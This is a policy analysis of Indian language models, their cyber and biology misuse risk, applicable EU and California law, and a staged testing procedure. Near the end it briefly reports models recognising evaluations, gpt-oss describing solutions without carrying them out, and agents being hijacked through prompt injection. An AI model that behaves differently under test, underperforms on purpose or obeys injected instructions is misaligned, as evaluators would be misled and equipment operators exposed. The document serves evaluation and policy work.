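Fraud and incitement are more likely harms because the text itself causes much of the damage. A model's fluency in Marathi is useful even to a criminal who speaks perfect English, since a Marathi-speaking victim has to believe the message. One odd phrase in a translation may not matter to someone studying a technical answer, but it could reveal that a message claiming to come from the victim's bank is fake.

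Sarvam-M gave harmful answers to 57% of persuasive requests about fraud and 41% of those involving hate speech. These rates probably matter more than its 79% for malware, because the model is already capable of helping with fraud and hate speech. Its rate for fraud was highest in Bengali, at 72%, compared with 50% in Hindi, so testing only in Hindi would have missed much of the problem.

Incitement also depends on local knowledge that an English test may not cover. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri based the *IndicSafe* prompts partly on statements from Indian forums and false WhatsApp rumours about religious communities. GPT-4o labelled the answers to one question about caste superiority unsafe in English and Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. GPT-4o may itself miss an insult in Odia, so a developer would want speakers of the language to check a sample of the labels.

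Foreign models can also write scams and hate speech in Hindi, so an Indian model may add little risk there. It probably adds more in languages that foreign models write badly, and in mass messaging, where a cheap model that runs on the criminal's own computer is convenient.

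## Would the planned trillion-parameter models need testing, and would any law require it?

Sarvam AI's planned trillion-parameter model would probably need cyber-capability testing, because Sarvam intends it partly for cybersecurity and it should be much better at software than any earlier Indian model. No Indian law would require the testing. The EU's AI Act might if Sarvam offered the model in Europe, but California's frontier-model law almost certainly wouldn't.

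### The plans

Sarvam announced the model in July 2026. Financial Express reported that Pratyush Kumar expected to complete it within six months, or by about January 2027, and said it would specialise in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific reasoning. Sarvam will train it from scratch on 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which it called the country's largest deployment of computing power.

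The date could slip. Aryan reported that S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's secretary, said in late November only that the government was continuing to support Sarvam as it worked towards the model. In NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*, Krishnan says the frontier model will come "in due course".

Sarvam can probably pay for a long training run. Mint describes a reported $75 million funding round led by Nvidia, a few months after another of $234 million. Running 10,000 GPUs for 90 days would take 21.6 million GPU-hours and cost about $65 million at $3 per GPU-hour. The real price may be quite different, and Sarvam also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

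BharatGen is further from a trillion-parameter model. Its founding director, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, told Mint that the next step was a model of 70 to 100 billion parameters and "eventually" one that size, but gave no date for either. BharatGen has had 1,400 GPUs from the IndiaAI Mission, about a seventh of the number Sarvam plans to use.

The subjects Sarvam has chosen for the new model affect the risk more than its number of parameters does. The best reason for not testing the March version of Sarvam-105B for cyber capability is that it is bad at software and worse at command-line work. If the new model meets Sarvam's goals, that reason will no longer apply. Better scientific reasoning could also make the new model more helpful in biology, though that gain would probably be smaller.

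Sarvam doesn't seem to have said whether it will publish the new model's weights. It published the weights of both its March models, so another open release is plausible.

### Why the government wants a stronger model

The IndiaAI Mission was funding large models well before 2026, but American limits on model access made the work more urgent. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's latest models abroad, citing national security. Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras, says the order directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals.

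Indian users regained one of the two models, Fable 5, on 1 July. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the more advanced one, Mythos 5, remained available only to the original members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted partners. Krishnan said India was still seeking access but "cannot wait for that process". Meanwhile, the ministry was checking critical code with weaker models.

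CERT-In was using Claude Mythos again by November, but the episode had already strengthened the case for Indian models. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs the consultancy AI&Beyond, told Gupta that case-by-case approval could turn access to AI into a bargaining tool.

The government reportedly went further and asked the Indian developers Sarvam and BharatGen for a substitute, telling them to refine their existing models until they matched Mythos. It reportedly wanted to run the resulting models on isolated government computers. This account comes from Angel One's *Indian Government Working with Sarvam and BharatGen for Mythos-like AI Models* (2026), a post on a stockbroker's website that summarises a July report in The Economic Times.

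No official or company seems to have confirmed this on the record. Krishnan's remarks to a cybersecurity conference come closest, but he was describing the use of existing models. The request is still plausible, because Sarvam named cybersecurity as one of the new model's specialities in the same month.

Refining the existing models would almost certainly not be enough to meet the request. Claude Mythos Preview can sometimes carry out a long simulated network attack on its own, while the March version of Sarvam-105B failed at nearly every hard command-line task. The request makes more sense as a goal for the next generation of models.

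Kumar has described AI in similar terms. In September he said, "This is a weapon system now," according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*. He wanted India to speed up its work on AI and build a "defence layer", and he warned that things could "go the other way if not regulated".

Before relying on a model to find flaws in government software, the government would presumably want to know whether it could, so it would have to do part of a cyber test anyway. It would then need to test whether the model could also exploit the flaws and carry out a long attack without help.

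### Does the marginal-risk argument still apply?

In January 2027, an attacker may still have access to a better model than Sarvam's new one, because Chinese developers will probably have released models stronger than GLM 5.3 by then. If so, Sarvam's new model might add little to the danger even if it is much better than Sarvam-105B.

The March version of Sarvam-105B was a long way behind frontier models, but a new trillion-parameter model trained for cybersecurity is much less certain to be behind them. It might be slightly behind or slightly ahead, and nobody could tell which from general benchmarks.

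Another difficulty comes from Kumar's own defence of building Indian models, which was that Chinese ones might become closed, perhaps as early as the next quarter. Existing downloads would remain, so the baseline would not fall, but it would rise more slowly. An Indian model could then become one of the strongest open models simply because Chinese developers had stopped releasing theirs.

Officials also make large claims about the models when they want departments to use them. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) quotes one official as saying that some domestic models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but gives no measurement to support this. It also describes a possible push for Indian models in defence and aerospace, which could include asking some departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. Officials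 can't assume that Indian models are too weak to test if they believe the 80% figure, and they should be more careful about recommending the models to the armed forces if they don't.

### How much compute would the model take?

Sarvam hasn't published the number of active parameters or training tokens, so any estimate of the training compute depends on assumptions. One approach starts from the model. Suppose that it is a mixture of experts, like Sarvam's March models, with 50 billion active parameters, and that Sarvam trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

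6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The other approach starts from the hardware. Suppose that each Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and that Sarvam runs all 10,000 for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 35% of that speed:

10,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 35% × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware estimate is ten times higher because it assumes that one training run uses the whole cluster for three months. At the same speed, the cluster would finish a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine days. Sarvam will probably spend much of the rest of the three months on experiments, reinforcement learning and other models, so 6 × 10²⁵ is a high-end estimate. But Sarvam would have little reason to assemble 10,000 GPUs for one model if it needed them for only nine days, so the true figure may well lie between the two estimates.

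Small changes in the assumptions can move the model across a legal threshold.

| Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) | Over the EU's 10²⁵? | Over California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 98 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 10,000 GPUs for 90 days, 16-bit | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 10,000 GPUs for 90 days, 8-bit at twice the speed | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

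The figure of 98 billion active parameters holds if the new model uses the same proportion of its parameters for each token as Sarvam-105B. That many active parameters alone would take it past the EU threshold. With 50 billion, it would cross the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. At 16-bit precision, the cluster would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 147 days.

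6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about eight times the estimate for the first stage of Sarvam-105B's training and just under a third of the estimate for GPT-4. The higher figure is three times the GPT-4 estimate but about an eighth of the one for Grok 4. By compute, the new model would probably still be well behind the frontier.

However, compute is a poor guide to how dangerous the model would be. Moonshot AI says its Kimi K2, which also has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the lower estimate for Sarvam. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot built from it, is far better than Sarvam-105B at repairing software. Sarvam may not match Moonshot's data and methods, but it will have enough compute to build a model that is much better at software than its current one.

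The smaller of BharatGen's two planned models could take more compute to train than the larger. A 100-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens, twice as much as the sparse trillion-parameter model in the example. If BharatGen's 1,400 GPUs are H100s running at 35% of full speed, training would take more than nine months. BharatGen is therefore likely to choose a sparse design, as it did for Param2, or get more processors.

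### What the EU would require

The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B already meet that definition, judging by their estimated training compute.

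The Commission also counts uploading a model to a public download site as placing it on the market. Sarvam's March models are on Hugging Face, where Europeans can download them, so Sarvam probably has some duties under the Act already. The Act normally requires a developer to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data.

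Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but not from the copyright policy or the data summary. Sarvam's Apache 2.0 licence should qualify. Param2's licence probably doesn't qualify, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use. None of these duties involves testing for dangerous capabilities.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross this threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks among the risks to assess.

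An open licence does not exempt developers from these duties. Lawmakers evidently thought the benefits of openness justified less paperwork for ordinary models, but not less testing for the most powerful ones.

Under the Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Being behind the frontier supports this argument, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If Sarvam's model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train but was two years behind the leaders, Sarvam could submit benchmark results showing this. The developer has to support the argument with measurements, and the Commission can reject it.

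The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of parameters, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it in the EU. It seems unlikely to do this for an Indian model with few European customers, though it would have more reason to if outside testers found the model unusually good at cyberattacks.

Sarvam could avoid the Act by keeping the model off the EU market. The Act would not cover a model that runs only on Indian government networks. A downloadable model is harder to keep off the EU market, because Sarvam would need a licence that excludes the EU, as Tencent has used for some of its Hunyuan models. Such a licence would not be open-source in the usual sense, and it would not stop anyone determined to misuse the model.

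The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Collecting a fine from a company with no European office would be difficult. Sarvam might care more about losing European customers, who could refuse to use a model that doesn't comply.

### What California would require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Of the four estimates in the table, only the one that assumes three months of 8-bit training exceeds this threshold, and only slightly. Sarvam-105B's training compute is less than a hundredth of the threshold.

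Even if the model were above the threshold, Sarvam would probably not have to test it. SB 53 places its main safety duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and summarise the results when they release a model. Mint puts Sarvam's value at about $1.5 billion, so its revenue is very unlikely to be near $500 million.

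A smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must still publish basic information about the model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. But it could release the model without measuring its biological or cyber capability.

SB 53 has no exemption for open models, and letting other people copy or modify a model counts as deploying it. It is less clear whether the law would apply to an Indian developer, because it does not specify how it covers companies abroad. The question has more practical importance now that Sarvam has opened an office in San Francisco.

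SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but not another company's model, to show that its model's answers added nothing new. Under that rule, the argument that GLM 5.3 already gives the same answers would not help Sarvam.

The table summarises how the two laws would probably treat Sarvam's models.

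| Legal category | Trigger | Dangerous-capability testing required? | Sarvam-105B | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model | Over 10²³ FLOP | No | Yes | Yes, if offered in the EU |
| EU model with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Yes | No | Possibly, if offered in the EU |
| California frontier model, smaller developer | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | Probably not |
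| California frontier model, large developer | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | Must publish and follow its own plan for assessing catastrophic risks | No | No |

### How Indian policy has changed

India briefly tried to control the release of AI models in 2024. On 1 March, shortly after Google's Gemini angered the government with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the IT ministry sent an advisory to online platforms. The ministry told them to get explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested, and to label those models as fallible.

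Start-ups objected, and a minister replied that the advisory was for large platforms. Two weeks later the ministry replaced it with a version that still required labels but no longer required permission. It was also doubtful whether such an advisory could bind anyone.

Even the stricter version would have done little about dangerous capabilities. The ministry was concerned with false, biased or unlawful answers. A model that gave accurate and useful advice on breaking into a power company would not have been unreliable in this sense, and labelling it as fallible would not have made it safer.

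The *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 moved further away from controls, recommending focused amendments to existing laws instead of a separate AI law. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) argues that the 66-page document relies largely on companies regulating themselves and offers little on liability. Krishnan defended the approach as a deliberate choice not to lead with regulation.

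That position lasted only a few months. According to Business Standard, by June 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), a coordinating group the ministry formed in April, was working on a law and a risk framework. The framework would set rules for frontier companies that serve Indian users, create a sandbox for developing AI products, and let the government order a company to stop a particular tool in an emergency. The ministry does not appear to have issued the framework yet.

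The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported in July that Krishnan said the time had probably come for separate legislation. Later that month, he pointed out that the US, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now controlling access to frontier models. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) quotes him as saying this showed how thinking had evolved. So the American restrictions encouraged India both to build stronger models and to consider regulating them.

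### The consultation paper

On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. Two weeks later he said that the risks had crossed a "threshold" and that a law was now needed. The ministry was still drafting the paper on 4 November, Hindustan Times reported.

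On 24 November, officials told NDTV that the paper was going through internal checks. It would then go to other ministries before the public saw it, according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*. The next day, Krishnan said it was in the "final stages" and would come out shortly, as Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon* reported. No news outlet seems to have reported its release by 3 December.

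Reports conflict on what the government will propose. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* says officials were weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. In late October, officials told NDTV that one option was "a vetting process before it rolls out", possibly with testing in a sandbox. But the officials NDTV spoke to in November wanted to use existing laws where possible rather than build a completely new system. Hindustan Times read Vaishnaw's own remarks as pointing towards regulating harms, not licensing models.

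Pre-release vetting might require a cyber test of Sarvam's trillion-parameter model. A law about harms might punish somebody only after an attack, and it would be hard to prove that the attack had depended on one particular model.

Leaving the matter to industry regulators would not fill the gap. An official told Hindustan Times that rules could be tighter in critical sectors such as banking, because a strict rule from the IT ministry would affect everyone. That makes sense for a bank's lending software, but the danger from a downloaded model comes from people whom no banking or telecoms regulator supervises.

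Officials have also discussed restricting some users, limiting some functions and stopping a system that becomes unsafe, but none of these measures would work on downloaded copies of an open model.

A law is very unlikely to be ready in time for Sarvam's new model. NDTV Profit's sources expected a 60-day public consultation and possibly a bill in Parliament's Budget Session, which usually runs from late January to early April. If the paper came out in mid-December, comments would close in mid-February, leaving only a few weeks to revise and introduce a bill. The ministry would then probably need to write detailed rules. India's data protection law passed in August 2023, and its rules followed more than two years later.

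Officials told NDTV that the government needs a law before it can impose restrictions like those the US imposed in June. But it could make a test a condition of its support for the trillion-parameter model without waiting for Parliament. It could also make a test a condition of inclusion on the list of AI models approved for government use that it announced on 8 October.

### What would count as a frontier model?

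The proposed law's effect on Indian developers will depend heavily on how it defines a frontier model. NDTV reported that officials have discussed using training compute, capability or both. They also worry that a broad definition would burden start-ups and researchers, and that a narrow one would miss serious risks.

Here is how four possible definitions would probably treat three Indian models and a strong foreign model that an Indian company had retrained for cybersecurity. The entry for Sarvam-105B refers to its March weights.

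| Definition | Sarvam-105B | EKA-1 | Sarvam's trillion-parameter model | Retrained foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²³ FLOP | Covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered if the original training counts |
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered | Possibly covered if the original training counts |
| Close to the world's best models | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
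| Able to complete a fixed set of difficult cyber tasks | Probably not covered | Unknown | Quite possibly covered | Probably covered |

It is hard to choose the threshold for a compute definition. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover some very small models. Param2 would reach it if BharatGen trained the model on about seven trillion tokens, and Chariot-1 would reach it at a little over four trillion. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could miss a model like Kimi K2, which is much more capable at software than any Indian model with published scores.

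A compute rule also needs to specify whose compute counts. If an Indian company downloaded GLM 5.3 and used a small amount of compute to train it further on cybersecurity, the result would probably be more dangerous than Sarvam-105B. A rule that counted only the Indian company's own training would not cover it. The EU's guidelines partly address this by treating a company as the developer of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, but useful cyber training would probably take far less.

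A definition based on capability is closer to the concern, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether the definition covers it. A developer that never runs the test could honestly say that it knows of no dangerous capability. The law would therefore need a simpler rule for who must run at least a short test, perhaps based on compute, open release or training for cybersecurity.

A law's coverage would also depend on whether it compares a model with its rivals or with a fixed standard. Suppose that in 2028 Sarvam releases a model as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview was in April 2026. If the frontier has kept advancing, a relative definition would exempt the model. A fixed standard would cover it, and the developer could then argue that attackers already had something better. The better choice depends on whether India wants developers to make that comparison themselves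 or wants the law to assume that attackers already have something better.

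## What testing would be in proportion to the risk?

The March version of Sarvam-105B would need a week or two of automated biology tests and probably nothing more. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model would need much more cyber testing, including an attempt to make it more dangerous by retraining it. Both could go through the same procedure, which starts with cheap tests and moves on to expensive ones only if the results justify them.

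*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) weighs what a test can reveal against the burden it imposes, and recommends starting with simple prompts or multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed at real ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar policy from a developer that starts with public question sets and only later tests, in a safe environment, whether a model can attack well-protected systems.

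### Four steps

The procedure in the table is this report's own combination of published practices. Its staffing, times and cut-offs are rough judgements unless the text below gives a source. The reference model is an open model that its developer has already tested with worst-case fine-tuning. This is currently gpt-oss-120b, since hardly any other developer has reported such a test.

| Step | Purpose | People | Computing | Time | Go on if |
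|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparison | Check whether the model is clearly weaker than the reference model | One engineer | A few standard benchmarks | One to three days | It is close on science or software, its developer trained it for biology or cybersecurity, or scores are missing |
| 2. Automated tests | Measure biological and cyber ability directly | Two engineers, a biologist and a security specialist | One eight-GPU server for a model like Sarvam-105B | One to three weeks | It clearly beats the reference model in either field, or completes a long simulated attack |
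| 3. Worst-case fine-tuning and expert red-teaming | Find out how dangerous a skilled team could make it | A training team and several outside specialists | From a few GPUs to $1 million or more | One to three months | The retrained model gives clearly better biological help than other open models |
| 4. Human uplift trial | Find out whether people do better with the model | Dozens or hundreds of volunteers, and laboratory staff | Little | Several months | There is no further step; the developer or government decides about release |

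Step one works only if the same tester has scored both models. Sarvam AI reports 45.0 for Sarvam-105B on the software test SWE-bench Verified and 50.6 for gpt-oss-120b, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured 42.6 for gpt-oss. Comparing Sarvam's 45.0 with CAISI's 42.6 would wrongly suggest that the Indian model was ahead.

Running a question set can cost very little. The whole evaluation in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, cost $2.07 to run with the open model GLM-5 and $3.73 with GLM-5.1. Biology questions might need longer answers, but even ten times the cost would be affordable.

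Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is a good example of step two. Meta tested an open model with 32 billion parameters, about the size of Sarvam-30B, against three other open models, including gpt-oss-120b. It gave each model ten attempts of up to 15 minutes each at 62 hacking tasks. Testing one model this way takes at most 155 hours, or less than a day if ten attempts run at once.

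Meta's model solved 10 of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a public set taken from hacking competitions, while the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. In biology, Meta's model did no better than the others. Meta concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add much risk, and published them.

It did not try worst-case fine-tuning, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for an open model, since one expert can publish an altered copy for everyone else. But the omission matters less for a model that is clearly less capable than one already tested that way.

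The cost rises sharply at step three. Casper and colleagues point out that tests involving retraining need so much computing that they are hard to run on many models. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing. For cyberattacks, testing can end at step three, because if a model carries out an attack by itself, no volunteers are needed to show what it can do.

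Step four is a last resort. The laboratory trial near Boston lasted eight weeks and could have taken up to 24,000 hours of its 153 participants' time. A later SecureBio and RAND analysis of the transcripts, listed in Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Biologists could look for such errors in step three and might find so many that a trial would be pointless.

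### What CAISI measured

CAISI has done the best-known government tests of models behind the frontier. In September 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI has since tested several other Chinese models, and it tested the most recent one with the UK's AISI.

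| Model | Results published | Cyber test | Result | Leading American result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Cybench | 40.0% | 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Cybench | 40.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond, 285 hard hacking puzzles | 32%, estimated from a sample | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 70.5% |
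| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32-step simulated network attack | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |

CAISI also checks developers' claims. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them or chosen them to make its model look good.

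The results for Kimi K2 Thinking show why it is unwise to rely on one cyber test. The model scored lower than gpt-oss on Cybench (40.0% to 49.5%) but higher on CVE-Bench, another cyber test (50.5% to 42.2%).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was complete 22 days after the model's release. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of the ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack on known software flaws. A developer that tested only openly malicious requests would have greatly overestimated the model's safety.

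The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was faster. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. It used only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tests based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

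These evaluations are a better precedent for cyber testing than for biology testing. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. CAISI also chose leading Chinese models, all probably stronger than Sarvam-105B. Meta's test is closer to the Indian case because it covered both cyber and biology and used a fairly small model.

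Singapore, Japan and South Korea might offer closer parallels, but none seems to have published a biological or cyber capability test of a domestic model.

### Where Sarvam-105B would stop

Cyber testing of the March version of Sarvam-105B would stop at step one. The model scored below gpt-oss-120b on software even in Sarvam's own table, scored little more than half as much on Artificial Analysis's general index, and failed nearly every hard command-line task.

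The comparison is less clear for biology. Sarvam-105B reportedly answered only about three fewer graduate-level science questions correctly than gpt-oss. That gap is too small to count the model as clearly weaker, so Sarvam-105B would go on to step two for biology.

The tester would run Sarvam-105B and gpt-oss on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology questions, and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Sarvam-105B would probably do no better than gpt-oss, given its lower general scores, and in that case testing could stop. If Sarvam-105B did clearly better, the tester should first look for a simple explanation, such as gpt-oss refusing some of the questions. If the lead was real, Sarvam-105B would go on to step three.

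Beating human experts on these questions would be a poor reason to move a model to step three. Many open models already beat them, so nearly every new model would go to that step.

### Where the trillion-parameter model would stop

Sarvam's planned model would go past step one, whatever its general scores, because Sarvam intends it partly for cybersecurity. It would almost certainly go past step two as well, because a cybersecurity model released in 2027 that could not beat gpt-oss, from August 2025, would fail commercially.

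Step two would still be worth doing carefully, because it would show how the new model compares with what attackers already have. Testers could use the simulated attack used to test Kimi K3. A model that stalled around step 11 of the attack, as GLM-5.2 did, would probably add little danger. One that completed the attack several times in ten attempts would be stronger than Kimi K3, though Chinese developers may have released something better by then.

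The simulated attack is cheap to run. At the price AISI gave for DeepSeek V4-Pro, ten full attempts would cost about $12. If Sarvam's model cost 20 times as much to run, the total would be about $240, while the training run might cost $65 million.

In step three, Sarvam would train a copy of the model to be as good at attacks as possible and give it better tools. It should do the same with the strongest open rival, because comparing a retrained Indian model with an unaltered Chinese one would make the Indian model look more dangerous than it is. If the two did about equally well, Sarvam would have a good argument for publishing the weights. If its own model did clearly better, Sarvam could keep the weights private and offer the model to vetted customers.

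Cyber testing would therefore stop at step three. The model would probably beat gpt-oss on biology if Sarvam meets its goals for scientific reasoning, so biology testing would go to step three too. A human trial would make sense only if the retrained model was clearly better than other open models at practical laboratory problems. Nobody can say yet whether it will be, because Sarvam has not released it.

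### When to test again

A model should go back to step one after a large update to its weights. Reasonable triggers would be further training that used more than a tenth of the original compute, a gain of ten points or more on a software or agent benchmark, or any new training aimed at biology or cybersecurity. Sarvam's November update meets the benchmark trigger, since the company's average on agent tasks rose by 31 points, so the model's earlier low scores are no longer enough to exempt it from cyber tests.

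Safeguards need retesting even after small changes. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested several variants of OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that all the variants had the same underlying checkpoint. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests on one sensitive task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

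Another option is to test every six months, which panellists at the India AI Impact Summit discussed for biological AI, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026). Running a full test this frequently seems excessive for an open model whose weights have not changed. A short check for better tools or altered copies would usually be enough.

Deployment in critical infrastructure should trigger a separate test. If a power company installs EKA-1 on a closed network, the tester should run the cyber part of step two with the tools that the company's staff will have, and compare EKA-1 with whatever else is on that network.

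The company should also test whether outsiders can hijack the model with hidden instructions (prompt injection). CAISI found in 2025 that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow such instructions. Hijacking is a different problem from a model helping a criminal user, and it can make even a fairly weak model dangerous if the model controls important equipment.

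### How a test can mislead

The easiest mistake is to underestimate a model by testing it badly. Meta and CAISI both ran gpt-oss on Cybench. Meta generously counted a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, yet it measured only 27.5%, while CAISI measured 49.5%. They may have used somewhat different versions of the model or the test, but Meta also noticed that gpt-oss sometimes described a solution without carrying it out, which Meta suspected was a mild form of refusal.

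Small details of the test setup can also lower a model's scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt its developer recommended. A sensible precaution is to reproduce one of the developer's published scores before starting the dangerous-capability tests, as CAISI did. A much lower score probably means something is wrong with the setup. A tester should also remove the model's refusals if they affect more than a few answers.

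A low score on an old question set such as the Virology Capabilities Test is still reassuring, but a high score is now too common to mean much. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that test.

The test questions may also have been in the models' training data, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes can inflate a model's apparent ability. In a dangerous-capability test, this would usually cause a false alarm, which is a safer error than missing a real danger. But if the questions were in gpt-oss's training data and not in Sarvam-105B's, Sarvam-105B would look safer by comparison than it is.

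Private questions reduce this risk. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI (now CAISSI). Scale AI kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them.

Secrecy also matters because some test material could help an attacker. Liu and colleagues published their biology benchmark but omitted the prompt for one sensitive task. Open weights make it easier to keep test material secret, because a tester can download Sarvam-105B and run it on an isolated machine, so Sarvam doesn't have to see the questions. With a closed model, the questions usually pass through the developer's servers.

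Even a well-run test cannot prove that a model has no dangerous abilities. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which could affect the results. This is probably a smaller problem for a model as weak as Sarvam-105B. The tester should still report which weights it tested, what tools it used and how hard it tried to elicit dangerous abilities, because just calling the model "safe" would encourage people to rely on it in situations the test did not cover.

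### Who should run the tests?

No single tester is the best choice for every step.

| Tester | Main advantage | Main disadvantage | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the weights early and knows how to train the model | Wants a good result | Step one and the retraining in step three |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Could answer to the public and keep results secure | Had no formal existence in October 2026 | Commissioning tests and receiving results |
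| Foreign government institute | Has experienced staff and private tests | Has its own national interests | Checking models with public weights |
| Private evaluator | Can start quickly and may have rare expertise | Needs funding and may depend on developers for access | Biology in steps two and three |

The developer has to do some of the testing, since outsiders can't easily test weights before release. But DeepSeek's flattering account of its own V4 Pro is a reason to have someone else check the results. Rudra Chaudhuri argued in Hindustan Times that the armed forces should not rely on a seller's own checks of a system that might one day help them decide when to use force.

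Foreign institutes have the most experience, but India may not want to rely on them. CAISI's 2025 announcement about DeepSeek quoted the US commerce secretary saying that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. These remarks don't make CAISI's measurements of DeepSeek wrong, but an Indian official might hesitate to give the same centre an unreleased model meant for defending government networks. The objection is much weaker for Sarvam-105B because CAISI can already download it.

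A private evaluator could fill the gap in biology. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. A contract for an Indian model should guarantee the same independence and let the evaluator report serious findings to the government.

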